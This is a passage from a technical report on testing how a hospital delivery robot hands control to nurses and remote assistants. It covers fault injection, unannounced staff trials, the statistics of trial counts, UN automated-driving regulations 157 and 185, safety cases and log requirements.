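| Frozen assistant screen | Freeze the picture but keep the connection up, then pour water in the robot's path | The screen marks the picture as old within 2 seconds, and the robot refuses any permission based on it |
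| Crashed lease holder | Kill the navigation program while it drives; in another run, freeze it for 5 seconds | The base stops, the gripper holds the tray, a nurse can take over within 10 seconds, and a program that wakes up again does not regain the wheels |
| Failed scanner | Unplug it; in another run, feed the monitor one old scan repeatedly | Braking starts within 0.3 seconds |

The 1.26 m is the monitor's cautious stopping distance of 1.14 m plus the 0.12 m that the base travels while the arbiter waits for a message.

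A frozen screen is more dangerous than a blank one because it still shows the assistant a normal corridor. The testers need water rather than a trolley for this run, because the robot's scanner would detect a trolley and stop the base, and the fault in the assistant's screen would go unnoticed. A repeated scan is dangerous for a similar reason, since the corridor it shows as free may now be blocked. Real scans always differ slightly, so the monitor can treat three identical ones in a row as a failure.

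When a fault occurs matters as much as its type, so testers should cause each of the four faults at each of the seven handover steps, once with the base moving and once with it at rest. This makes 56 cases. They should also combine faults that share a cause. For instance, a power failure can cut the robot's link and freeze the assistant's screen at the same time.

### People who do not expect the request

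To measure real response times, the hospital can tell staff that tests will take place over the next two months, but not when or where. The robot carries vials of coloured water. An observer follows at a distance with a wireless stop button and calls off the test if a patient needs the nurse. Only each nurse's first response counts, and some tests take place at night.

Suppose the robot heads for the alcove after 40 seconds without an answer, and the hospital wants at least 95 percent of nurses to respond before then. The robot passes if 59 randomly chosen nurses all respond in time. If 5 percent of nurses were too slow, its chance of passing would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent.

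With a limit of 25 seconds, the handover would almost certainly fail the same test, because exactly 95 percent of the nurses in the earlier example respond by then. With a limit of 40 seconds, about 99 percent respond in time, but the chance of passing is still only 55 percent. A test that allows one slow response among 93 nurses gives the same confidence and raises the chance of passing to 76 percent. The hospital has to choose which test to use before the first trial. If it adds trials after a failure until the result looks good, the stated confidence no longer holds.

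The observer should also ask each nurse why the robot stopped and what is holding the tray, because a quick response is not enough. The hospital could require that nine out of ten nurses answer both questions correctly and that the safety margin never falls below zero while they steer.

### A surge of requests

Testers don't need 300 stranded robots to create a surge. They can replay recorded requests to the control room at four times the normal rate for ten minutes, without warning the assistants on duty. The test shows whether measures such as holding robots at their charging stations take effect early enough to clear the backlog in less than the 40 minutes it would otherwise take. The hospital's criteria could be:

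- Every request about a possible injury reaches a person within 30 seconds.
- No robot in the simulation waits in a lift doorway or a fire door.
- The queue is back to normal within 20 minutes of the end of the surge.
- The assistants make no more mistakes than usual.

To check the last criterion, testers can mix in 50 pictures whose correct answers they know. Assistants who are normally right 98 percent of the time would get about one wrong, and would be very unlikely to make five or more errors by chance. The simulation should also let stopped robots block the ones behind them, since a jam can lead to more requests.

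### How many trials a claim needs

If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 percent, the result is 298.1, so supporting the claim takes 299 trials without a failure. The number of trials is roughly 3/p, where p is the failure rate.

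| Failure rate below | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A robot that only just meets the claimed failure rate will probably not pass. With a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and with a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent.

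The formula fails when the same few operators repeat the test, because each brings the same hearing, habits and training to every trial. Suppose one nurse in 20 cannot hear the robot's tone. If ten nurses take 30 trials each, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten can hear it. The hospital would then record 300 perfect trials, although 5 percent of its nurses would miss every request. With 299 different nurses, the chance of overlooking the problem is less than one in a million. For anything that depends on the person, the ten nurses count as ten trials, which show only that fewer than about 26 percent of nurses have the problem. The ten nurses also get faster with practice and start to expect the request.

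Killing the same program at the same moment 299 times tests only one case, so machine trials should vary the speed, load and timing. An automated rig that completes a transfer every 20 seconds can run 2,995 varied trials in about 17 hours, which a test with nurses could not do.

Even many trials cover only the conditions in which they took place. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that model fidelity limits what a simulation can establish, while scenario coverage and duration limit physical tests. Results from a dry, level corridor therefore do not apply to a wet ramp. After a significant change, such as a different alert tone or gripper, the designer has to repeat the tests whose results the change could affect.

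### The approval tests for automated lane keeping

For cars, United Nations Regulation No. 157 combines an audit with physical tests. In the March 2023 version, four parts of the approval relate to handovers.

| Part | What the approval authority does | Evidence about handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Examines the hazard analysis, validation results and safety management, with spot checks | Which situations trigger a request, and how the car recognises an available driver |
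| Fault check | Simulates a fault in at least one unit | The car's reaction, its warnings and whether the driver can control it |
| Track tests | Chooses the speeds, obstacles and road curves | Planned and unplanned requests, stronger warnings, an unbuckled driver, the stop when nobody responds |
| Road test | Observes a car without faults in real traffic | Overrides by steering wheel, accelerator and brake |

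The road test lasts at least 5 hours in heavy congestion and, if the system is designed for it, 10 hours in free-flowing traffic. Alternatively, the authority can end the test after 16 hours if all the mandatory situations have been covered. Events that would lead to a takeover request, such as a toll station or the end of a motorway, are only recommended. If they do not occur, the manufacturer can supply results from its own tests.

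Fifteen hours of road testing without a serious failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that such failures occur less than once every 5 hours on average. The road test can therefore expose gross faults but not rare ones, so most of the evidence must come from the audit. The regulation reflects this by treating the road test as a complement to the other parts.

The prescribed track and road scenarios do not measure how long ordinary drivers take to respond, and tests with real users appear only as one example of how a manufacturer might validate its system. The fault check is also narrower than the one for the hospital robot, because the authority may not test several simultaneous failures. The unannounced trials and tests of combined faults would therefore give the hospital evidence that a car maker does not need for the prescribed tests.

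### Safety cases and monitoring after approval

Regulation No. 185, which the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, relies more on a safety case than on fixed tests. It is not yet in force, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date. UNECE (2026), the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum, lists final edits from June that changed the requirements for the fallback and data recording. A manufacturer that prepared its evidence from the January draft should check that evidence against the adopted text.

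A parallel global technical regulation serves countries that belong to a different UN agreement, including the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a safety management system, a safety case, validation (by simulation, on a track and on real roads), and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Each country decides how much of it to adopt. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the regulation's requirements and test procedures were feasible and whether they conflicted with US standards.

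A safety case for the hospital robot could start from the claim that an unanswered request does not lead to an injury. That claim depends on three others: the robot brakes in time, it never waits in a doorway, and anyone can push it aside. The fault tests support the first, the surge test supports part of the second, and a trial with the release handle supports the third. An assessor should look for evidence that is narrower than the claim it supports. For example, if all the unannounced trials took place by day, they do not show that anyone will answer at night.

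The quality of a safety case also depends on who assesses it. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval (GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the exchange). A country that accepts the approval therefore relies on the granting authority's judgement.

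Monitoring in service can catch what the tests missed if the reports cover the right events. In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International noted that manufacturers need not report conflicts during the fallback if the vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition. A car could force others to brake hard while it pulled over and still count as a success. The hospital should record both whether the robot reached the alcove and its lowest safety margin on the way.

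A robot that makes ten requests a day produces 300 real requests a month. These come from ordinary work, including nights, so they are a good check on the tests. But the same thirty nurses answer most of them, so the hospital cannot treat them as 300 independent trials.

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* gives manufacturers more detailed advice. It sets the text of the rules beside explanations and examples, and covers safety cases and the credibility of simulations. The guidance is still provisional, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules a revised version for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

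### What the log must hold

Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. It stores every activation, handover request, and deactivation and the reason for it, as well as suppressed driver inputs, stopping manoeuvres, collisions and severe failures. Each entry includes the date, time and software version. Investigators must be able to read the data after a crash, even if the car has lost its main power, and the manufacturer must protect it from tampering.

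Regulation No. 157 requires recorded times to be accurate only to within one second. In that time the hospital robot travels 1.2 m and its controllers run 100 cycles, so an investigator might not be able to tell whether the base hit a bed before or after the nurse took over. The regulation partly solves this by requiring the record to show the order of events that share a time stamp. The robot should record that order and also time each event to a hundredth of a second.

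For the new rules, UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* (data storage system for automated driving) adds to the recorded data departures from the operational design domain, fallback responses, and continuous data on movement and sensors around events such as collisions. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires that investigators be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. A May 2026 proposal for the global regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. If a car crashes 12 seconds after a handover request, those images begin 5 seconds after the request, so the investigator also needs the event entries.

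The question of who commanded an actuator has several parts, and each needs its own record.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who held control authority? | Every grant and release for each actuator, with its number |
| Whose command arrived? | Every accepted or rejected command, with its sender, grant number, and times of sending and arrival |
| Did anything change the command? | The command before and after fading, blending and the monitor |
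| What did the actuator do? | Measured wheel speed, brake position, joint positions and finger force |
| What did the person see? | The message and picture on the display at that moment |
| Are the times comparable? | The difference between the devices' clocks, and every restart |

Suppose the base hits a bed 0.4 seconds after the nurse's first command. She has asked for 0.2 m/s throughout, and the software's last command was 0.5 m/s. With a one-second fade from the software's command to hers, the motors receive 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38 m/s, nearly twice the speed she asked for. If the log held only the grants of control, anyone reading it would put the whole blame on her.

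The arbiter should have its own small power reserve and store these records next to the motor electronics, because a crash of the navigation computer could otherwise erase the most important seconds of data. If the robot stores 100 records a second for each of its four actuators, at 50 bytes per record, it fills about 1.7 gigabytes a day. A cheap memory card can hold several weeks of records.

The log needs a test too. The designer can stage a collision with a foam block, film it, and give only the log to somebody who was not there. That person then has to say who or what was commanding each of the four actuators at ten chosen moments. The log passes if all 40 answers match the film and the testers' notes.
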